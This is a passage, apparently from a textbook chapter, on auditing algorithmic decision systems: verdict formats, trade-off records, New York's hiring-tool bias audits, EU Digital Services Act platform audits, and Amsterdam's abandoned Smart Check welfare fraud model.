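Even if the city chose the panel by lot, a majority could still outvote flagged applicants. A panel of 20 that mirrored the city's applicants would include only about two honest people whom the current software flags. The city could reserve more seats for flagged applicants, but they might still lose. If they had a veto, one group could block any system, which would bring back Binns's dilemma. A fixed limit on delays, set before the panel meets, protects them better because the majority cannot vote it away. Badano's condition would also require the majority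 to address the strongest complaints, even when few people share them.

Consultation that changes nothing may be the most common failure. Fontes and Jansen report that, according to recent evaluations, participation in Amsterdam's AI policies often came late and served mainly to consult people or legitimise decisions. Defenders of participation can reply that cities should ask people earlier. An auditor can check whether a city did so. She can also list the panel's recommendations, what the council did about each one, and its reasons for rejecting any. An unchanged plan does not prove bad faith, since the panel may have agreed with it. But if the city signed a five-year contract for the software before the panel first met, the members never had a real chance to change that choice.

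## Writing the verdict and judging whether the audit worked

Suppose the council chooses plan Y, which scores 50 for detection and 50 for protecting honest applicants. How the auditor reports that choice affects whether residents can tell what the city gave up.

### Four forms of verdict

| Form | Report on plan Y | What a reader learns about the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Pass | Y met the minimum of 40 on both criteria |
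| Single score | 50 out of 100 | Nothing |
| Profile | Detection 50, protection 50 | How Y does on each value |
| Reasoned opinion | The council accepted 700 wrongful delays to find 500 faulty applications, for reasons the auditor sets out and assesses | What the city gave up, and why |

A pass-or-fail verdict suits legal requirements and fixed limits. But plans that score 40 and 90 both pass, so a vendor has little reason to improve a plan that already passes. A single score, such as plan X's 58.5, makes plans easy to rank but doesn't show how a plan does on each value.

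A profile reports each result separately. For example, the Google Play audit report that Google (2025) published under the EU's Digital Services Act grades compliance with each legal obligation on four levels, from "in compliance" to "not in compliance". Separate grades don't show whether meeting one obligation more fully would have made another harder to meet. Two scores of 50 could result from an unavoidable trade-off or badly built software.

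A reasoned opinion can explain which it was, but it takes longer to read and is harder to compare with other cities' results. According to Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes*, the first audit reports under the Digital Services Act ran from 109 to 350 pages.

A platform's press office and its critics could both quote the same audit results accurately, depending on how the results are summarised. For the audits published in late 2025, KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself, counted 79% of opinions as positive, 15% as positive with comments and 6% as negative. But Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that 19 of the 21 platforms received a negative overall opinion, presumably because one failed obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative.

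The city's auditor can combine the forms by giving a pass or fail for each legal requirement and fixed limit, a profile of the measurements, and a short reasoned opinion on the trade-off.

### The trade-off record

For that opinion, she needs a record that the council made when it decided. If the minutes contained only "the council considered all relevant factors", she would have to guess how it decided.

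In this example, a detection score of 100 means finding all 1,000 faulty applications. A protection score of 100 means delaying no honest applicants, and a score of 0 means delaying 1,400, the number caseworkers would delay if they chose files by hand.

| Part of the record | Entry for plan Y |
|---|---|
| Values in conflict | Finding faulty applications, sparing honest applicants, privacy |
| Options considered | Plans X, Y and Z; the current and retrained software; two versions that read bank records |
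| Measured effects | Faulty applications found: X 900, Y 500, Z 200. Honest applicants delayed: X 1,120, Y 700, Z 140. Y delays 11% of honest applicants in the harbour district and 6% on the hill |
| Method of weighing | No reading of bank accounts, and at least 40 on both criteria. The council adopted these limits on 3 February and received the plans on 20 March. Only Y meets them |
| Who decided, and why | The full council, by 21 votes to 14. Majority: the city can afford to compensate up to 840 wrongly delayed people a year, which is the most the limit allows. Minority: Y misses 100 more faulty applications than the current software |
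| What the city owes those who lose | A letter giving reasons with every flag; for those it clears, back payment, an apology and compensation for late-rent charges |
| What would reopen the decision | More than 840 wrongful delays in a year; a harbour rate more than twice the hill's; a plan that does better without reading accounts. Otherwise, a review after 12 months |

A council could most easily mislead people in the row on options. If it listed only X, Y and Z, none of which reads bank records, people would not see the drawbacks of protecting privacy. The version that reads flagged applicants' bank records would find 70 more faulty applications than Y and delay 250 fewer honest people. The council may still be right to reject that version, but those 250 people should be able to find out that it did.

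The record should also include awkward facts about the method, such as that Y would have come last of the three plans under the council's weights of 0.55 for detection and 0.45 for protection. The fixed limits therefore determined the choice, and anyone who wants to challenge the decision should challenge those limits.

The auditor can check most of this without judging whether Y was the best choice. She can compare the dates with the council's correspondence, recalculate the effects from a sample of files, and ask ten people the city wrongly delayed whether they received an apology and compensation.

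### New York's published ratios

New York City has tried requiring a profile without a verdict. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Since July 2023, employers have had to commission an independent bias audit of such a tool every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The central figure in each audit is the ratio that the four-fifths rule uses:

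**impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group**

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

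The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and comply fully, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Even so, the four-fifths rule made 0.8 an informal target.

Few employers published anything at first. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the audit reports and candidate notices of 391 employers, as a job seeker might, in late 2023. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

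Employers that didn't publish an audit may not have broken the law. The law covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so two employers could use the same software and only one would have to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that breaks the law from one it doesn't cover.

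Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the researchers found were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, so the published ratios may not mean that the tools are fairer than critics think. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Withholding an audit could be rational, since the fines come to at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, while a discrimination lawsuit that used the published ratios could cost far more.

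By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because one report can contain dozens of ratios, but it shows that employers don't always hide bad results.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that 50 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex, and that all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, it would have advanced 40 of 150 women, and their ratio would be 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published ratios and found that 70% could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, but even when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, 28% could still be below 0.8.

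The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, concluded from 15 interviews with 17 practitioners and experts that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer. Auditors described struggling to get data from software vendors, who have no duties under the law. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave excellent results. Another had a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split because about half the national population is male. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

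The city did little to check the results. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

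Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. Employers would then know what the city expects, but a minimum alone would give those with bad results another reason to hide them. Requiring employers to send every audit to the city would probably help more, as long as they could no longer decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so they recommend a central public archive that keeps every year's audit.

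### Audits of the largest platforms

Auditors have a harder job under the Digital Services Act. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, elections, public health and other interests, and take measures against them. An independent auditor checks each service every year and, under the EU's audit rules, must judge whether the measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which requires weighing values. For example, removing more posts may reduce illegal content but also restricts lawful speech.

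The 19 platforms in the first round published their audit reports in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG had written 17 of them. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes how EY set its benchmarks for Facebook. EY copied the text of each legal duty and added Facebook's own definitions of the vague words where available. Facebook had defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours, and breaking the rules "frequently" as doing so at least seven times in a year. Under its contract, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation.

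This caution is understandable, because EY is an unelected accounting firm and would be making policy if it invented its own standard of proportionality. But when an auditor adopts the company's definition, the company makes the policy instead. Holznagel thinks auditors should interpret the law openly, even if they disagree with one another as lower courts do. The European Commission, which enforces the law against these platforms, could then correct them.

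Most opinions on the duties to assess and reduce risks were positive or positive with comments. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports and found that auditors had mostly checked procedure, such as whether a platform had documented its risks and linked them to measures. They usually recommended clearer policies or better records. For AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditors gave no opinion on the main risk duties, because the Commission was already investigating and might have evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this and notes that it leaves gaps where an independent check is most useful.

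Only X received negative opinions on these duties. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, objected to how X had assessed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but limits how widely they spread. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, although leaving the posts online can also create risk. FTI expected X to assess both effects. FTI could make this criticism without deciding how much borderline speech a platform should allow, just as the city's auditor can criticise a missing row in the council's record without choosing a plan.

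X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. For the second round it hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Companies can have good reasons to change auditors, and some EU rules require them to do so to protect the auditor's independence. Still, Albert asks whether a platform can simply replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one.

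Auditors may also be penalising candour. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. KPMG said it lacked evidence to confirm that TikTok's recommendation settings had worked throughout the year, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. EY gave YouTube a positive conclusion, writing that its sorting of minors from adults had been "validated with reasonable accuracy" without giving a method or accuracy figure. The law bans profiling-based advertising when a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, and EY accepted users' stated age as the test of this for Facebook.

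Four reports are a small sample, and the confidential versions may contain more evidence. But if the pattern is real, an auditor helps her client by leaving out what she couldn't establish. The city's auditor could avoid this by reporting "not shown" as a separate result, so readers don't mistake missing evidence for success or failure.

### Signs of a failed audit

A bad audit can look much like a good one, but some warning signs are visible in the report or its supporting files.

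A dated plan in the file would show that the auditor did not choose her measure after seeing the results. If she finds halfway through that the planned measure is flawed, she should publish the results for both the old measure and the new one.

Weights without reasons are another sign, especially when a small change would alter the ranking, as it would with plans X and Z.

Readers should also be suspicious of a clean pass that mentions no trade-off. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor who declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor declared that a tool had "failed". A system can sometimes improve on one value without worsening the others, as the city's retrained software did. But if the city's auditor gave full marks for all five values in the charter, readers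 should ask which designs she compared and how she defined each value.

The hardest sign to spot is a value judgement that looks like a technical finding. "The false positive rate of 7.8% is acceptable" reads like a measurement, but two engineers with the same data could disagree about it. The auditor should write that the rate is 7.8% and that the council accepts it for the reasons in its record. EY's test of "reasonable certainty" about age is similar, because it determines how many children who lie about their age will see targeted advertising. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms' audits on a duty to let influencers label paid content. All eight passed, although their auditors seemed to understand the duty differently.

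### Does disclosure change conduct?

There is little evidence that publishing an audit makes an organisation behave better. In the clearest case from New York, one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. That removed the software's bias from hiring for those jobs, but it may not have reduced discrimination, and the law doesn't require employers to publish figures on how human recruiters treat the same applicants.

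Some of the auditors interviewed said that the law had led clients to adopt wider checks on their use of AI. These auditors were well placed to see such changes, but they also sell those checks.

The law's supporters hoped job seekers would use the audits to avoid biased employers. The students' experience suggests few could. The students often found nothing in half an hour, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. None of the 18 reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Wright and colleagues summarise research from other fields, which found that disclosure helps some people in some circumstances and can backfire. In one field experiment, equal-opportunity statements in job advertisements discouraged minority applicants.

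In Europe, an auditor who gives anything less than a positive opinion must recommend improvements, so outsiders can check whether the platform made them. By KPMG's count, negative opinions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. Platforms may have improved their services, or only their paperwork. The percentages for positive, qualified and negative opinions add up to 100% in both rounds, so they seem to leave out the duties on which auditors gave no opinion. X's switch to an auditor that withheld its conclusions could have improved the figures even if X changed nothing.

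Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* looked at the platforms' own risk reports instead and found no substantive progress in how they addressed risks to elections and public debate. This is some evidence against a deeper change, but two rounds may be too few to expect one.

The city could collect better evidence about itself by publishing trade-off records and error rates for a random half of its benefit offices in the first year, while the auditor counts wrongful delays at all of them. If delays fall only where the city published, disclosure probably helped. If they fall everywhere, the cause might be the new software, or staff knowing that someone was counting.

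## A case from start to finish: Amsterdam's welfare screening system

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a system much like the invented city's, called Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch). Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes it as an algorithm to help determine which applications for social assistance need further investigation. The city tested it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it.

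Amsterdam's officials knew the risks of such a system. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a scorecard that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. For the new system, the city consulted experts, tested for bias and gave the journalists nearly everything they asked for.

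### The standard the city set itself

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to an investigator, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first look. According to internal documents described in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers.

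According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the system would spare up to 125 residents a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

The model used 15 data points. *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, lists information about address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each data point, so staff can see what raised a score. This would have met the main complaint the Rotterdam commission later made about xgboost. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an employee, who checked whether it deserved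 an investigation. A second employee investigated, and a third made the final decision.

The pilot's official goals were better detection, a lower proportion of false positives, less bias, and a more transparent process. They didn't include privacy or giving applicants a say, although the city did carry out a data protection assessment. Those two omissions caused the first serious conflict.

### The Participation Council says stop

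The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff presented Smart Check to it in late 2021, explaining the data, the parameters and the bias tests. After two more meetings, the Council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam summarises three objections:

- Variables such as year of birth made the algorithm discriminatory.
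- Processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The team conceded the first point and removed age and other variables. A year later the Rotterdam commission judged age suitable for selecting people for re-examination, so two panels that had considered age carefully disagreed about it. The Amsterdam panel included people the city might investigate, while the Rotterdam one consisted of professionals and office-holders.

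The Council supported its second objection with an estimate that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. At that rate, the nearly 1,600 applications in the later pilot would have included about 48 fraudulent ones. The city could reply that it already held the data and that caseworkers read the applications anyway, so the extra intrusion is much smaller than a search of everyone's bank records. Under a proportionality test, the objection would then depend mostly on whether the benefit was real, which nobody could know in 2022.

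The third objection was harder to answer by changing the model. Elected councillors heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked. Judged by the conditions for a fair procedure, the city did well at revising details but badly at letting anyone outside the project change the decision to go ahead.

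Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. He may have been right, but a panel that rejects every version may object to the system's purpose, which removing variables doesn't change. Members wanted the city to deal with the cost of living and the burden of documenting every change in their lives. Applying the "power test" discussed earlier would have meant asking whether officials had considered such alternatives before they chose a prediction model.

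### One model, several verdicts

To test for bias, the city chose to compare the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. Officials argued that equalizing this share spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly, whereas comparing how often flags are wrong concerns the efficiency of the predictions. Their reason is defensible, and they connected it to how investigations affect people.

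Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results by nationality. The last two rows below follow from the others by arithmetic:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| Detection rate | 44% | 59% |

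The model burdened non-Dutch applicants about 30% more than Dutch applicants by the city's measure, and 70% more by the false positive rate, which counts only people who did not warrant an investigation. Hellman's ratio also points to a bias against non-Dutch applicants, with about 73 wrong flags for every 100 missed cases, compared with 52 for Dutch applicants. However, flags were less reliable for Dutch applicants, so the model treated them worse by that measure.

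The city's measure counts wrongly flagged people as a share of their whole group. A group with a higher base rate has proportionally fewer people who can be wrongly flagged, so an equal share means a higher risk for each of them. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants, against 26% for Dutch applicants. An auditor concerned with the risk to honest applicants would have chosen the false positive rate instead.

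All these figures depend on the label "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. The model learned this label from 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had judged non-Dutch people more harshly, the 60% base rate would partly reflect that harsher treatment.

### Repairing the first model

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable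 groups than the caseworkers were.

To remedy this, the team reweighted the training data. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western files and 45 of 100 Western files carry the label "investigation-worthy". The developers can give each labelled non-Western file a weight of 0.875 and each labelled Western file a weight of 1.17, and adjust the unlabelled files in the opposite direction. In the weighted data, 52.5% of each group's files then carry the label, so the model is less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with it.

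Reweighting appears to work equally well whether the original difference came from biased caseworkers, in which case it corrects an error, or was real, in which case it introduces one. Only better data, such as a random sample of fully investigated applications, could show which is true. The city had heard a similar warning from a study that a researcher named Goedhart completed there in October 2020. According to CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, the study concluded that formulas for making algorithms fairer don't always work, and that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the initial data.

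In testing, the reweighted model nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, because flags on non-Dutch applicants had already been more reliable and the reweighted model flagged those applicants only on stronger evidence. Lighthouse Reports calls such a result mathematically guaranteed. That goes too far, because a better model can narrow several gaps at once even when it can't close them all.

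The team corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis didn't cover whether applicants had children. If the team had compared many versions of the model, with results for every group, it might have found one that treated both migrants and parents better.

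At this point the team had a strong case for the model. In internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and it seemed fairer. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. If the tests were right, relying on caseworkers would have meant more needless investigations and more bias. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said the city wanted to check only people who really needed checking. Until 2007 the city had sent someone to every applicant's home.

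### The pilot

The pilot ran from April to August 2023 according to Openresearch.amsterdam, from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. In all three accounts, real applicants now faced the consequences of being flagged.

These are the groups that each process was more likely to flag wrongly:

| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model in tests | Pilot |
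|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Children | Not tested | Parents | Parents, by more | Parents |

The model also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation. Lighthouse Reports found many more false positives relative to missed cases than in the earlier tests, and suspects that the threshold was too low.

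The training data make that suspicion plausible. More than half of the training files were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. Suppose a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that a file is worth investigating when half of all files are. When only 7% are, the same evidence implies a chance of about 9%. At the threshold, the city would then be accepting roughly ten needless investigations for each useful one. The true figure may differ, because the share caseworkers flagged may not be the share worth investigating. Either way, a technical setting determined how two of the city's goals were weighed against each other. If the council had first set a limit on needless investigations, someone would have had to check the threshold against it.

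Nobody has convincingly explained why the bias changed direction, and raising the threshold, though easy, would not have explained it. The pilot involved different applicants from the tests, and reweighting may have overcorrected. The pattern by nationality and sex also matches the caseworkers' own. That could be a coincidence, or staff may have applied their old habits, since they still judged which flags were wrong.

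### Why the accounts of the pilot differ

Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists report that the model was biased and no more effective than caseworkers.

The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile. If the number of investigations rose and a similar share found something, the model found more faulty applications than before, which could explain the favourable summary. But it must then also have put more people through investigations that found nothing. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Any claim that one performed better therefore relies on earlier figures for caseworkers. The journalists' account seems better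 supported, because it includes error counts and the officials they interviewed accepted that the pilot had gone badly.

The journalists and the city disagree mostly about what can be concluded about bias from the pilot data. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, 80 men and 98 women were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, that figure would be less than 4%. The journalists' finding that women received more wrong flags in the pilot is therefore compatible with the city's statement that it couldn't determine whether the model had a discriminatory effect. Lighthouse Reports also compared eight pairs of groups, which makes it more likely that at least one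 gap is due to chance.

"Inconclusive" still seems a poor summary for residents. The city could have published the counts and uncertainty for each group and said that it had failed to show equal treatment. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, is even less informative. It marks the system as out of use but still lists the claims from before the pilot, including that the model treats groups more equally and selects better than staff.

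The journalists' evidence has limits. EU data protection law kept the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce the results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation and considered the results for the reweighted model substantively the same as those the city had published, but the differences were too large to be rounding errors. Still, *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems are comparatively rare.

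### The decision to stop

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had advised the city informally for nearly two years when he saw the plan in February 2023. He warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect people who belong to several groups at once, such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. In early November he recommended ending the project. He argued mainly that the algorithm carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown the algorithm was necessary or useful enough to justify that risk.

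His first reason, on its own, would also rule out caseworkers, since they treat groups unequally too. His second is much stronger, because the pilot had failed to deliver the benefit that was supposed to outweigh the risk. A court applying the proportionality test could have rejected the system on that ground without deciding whether the model discriminated.

The team wanted to continue. De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, but he and others asked for more time, perhaps 12 months, to test and improve it. A year might just have been enough to test for a gap of 22%. Under the 10% assumption above, a study would need about 3,200 men and 3,200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, and at the pilot's pace, a year would have brought in between 3,800 and 6,400 applications. But the model's errors would have affected real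 applicants in the meantime. The city could have avoided this by letting caseworkers decide while the model scored the same files in the background, much as it had done before the pilot.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, he did so because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. He later told councillors that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot showing "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The council held a technical session in March 2024 and agreed on 17 April to end the project. (Openresearch.amsterdam dates the presentation of the final evaluation to February 2023, before the pilot, which must be a slip for 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* places the shelving in the fall of 2024, against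 November 2023 in the other accounts.)

The alderman's condition was in effect a fixed limit that no selection process can meet, because a larger sample makes a hidden gap between groups less likely but never rules it out. Caseworkers could not have met the condition either, and the city's own test had found them biased. The city could have tested both software and staff against a limit such as "no group may receive wrong flags more than 1.2 times as often as another", though both might have failed.

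Critics of profiling would accept that result. Amnesty International wants public bodies to stop using risk-profiling algorithms now, before any legal ban (van Trigt, 2026). A researcher interviewed in Werkend NL (2022) called random selection simpler and fairer because it excludes prejudice. But random selection would burden many more honest people, as at the student finance agency DUO. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, investigators would have to look into about 33 to find one case.

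### Was stopping a success?

Amsterdam did several things well. It tested the system before wide use, looked for unwelcome results, and gave outsiders the means to check them. An official who had the authority to stop the project did so, even though the city had spent roughly €500,000 on it and paid Deloitte another €35,000. Many organisations would have continued with a higher threshold and a more favourable measure.

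It came late, though. The Participation Council had asked the city to end the project more than a year before the first real applicant received a score. The Council could not have known how the pilot would turn out, and the city learned something by running it. But elected councillors could have debated the Council's questions about purpose and proportionality in 2022, without waiting for a pilot. IJmker worries that the careful protocols obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling the city considers justified, and that officials moved on without answering them.

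The decision also left the caseworkers' side of the comparison unexamined. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called it "a bit like no decision", because the city returned to a process with biases of its own. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said the Council had always maintained this. She saw this as a reason to fix the welfare system, while Berkers thought the algorithm should be judged less harshly because of it, but neither view justifies leaving the caseworkers' decisions unexamined.

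Such bias can stay hidden for a long time. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the fraud unit of the UWV, the national benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had held the internal analysis since the previous December. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its own welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.
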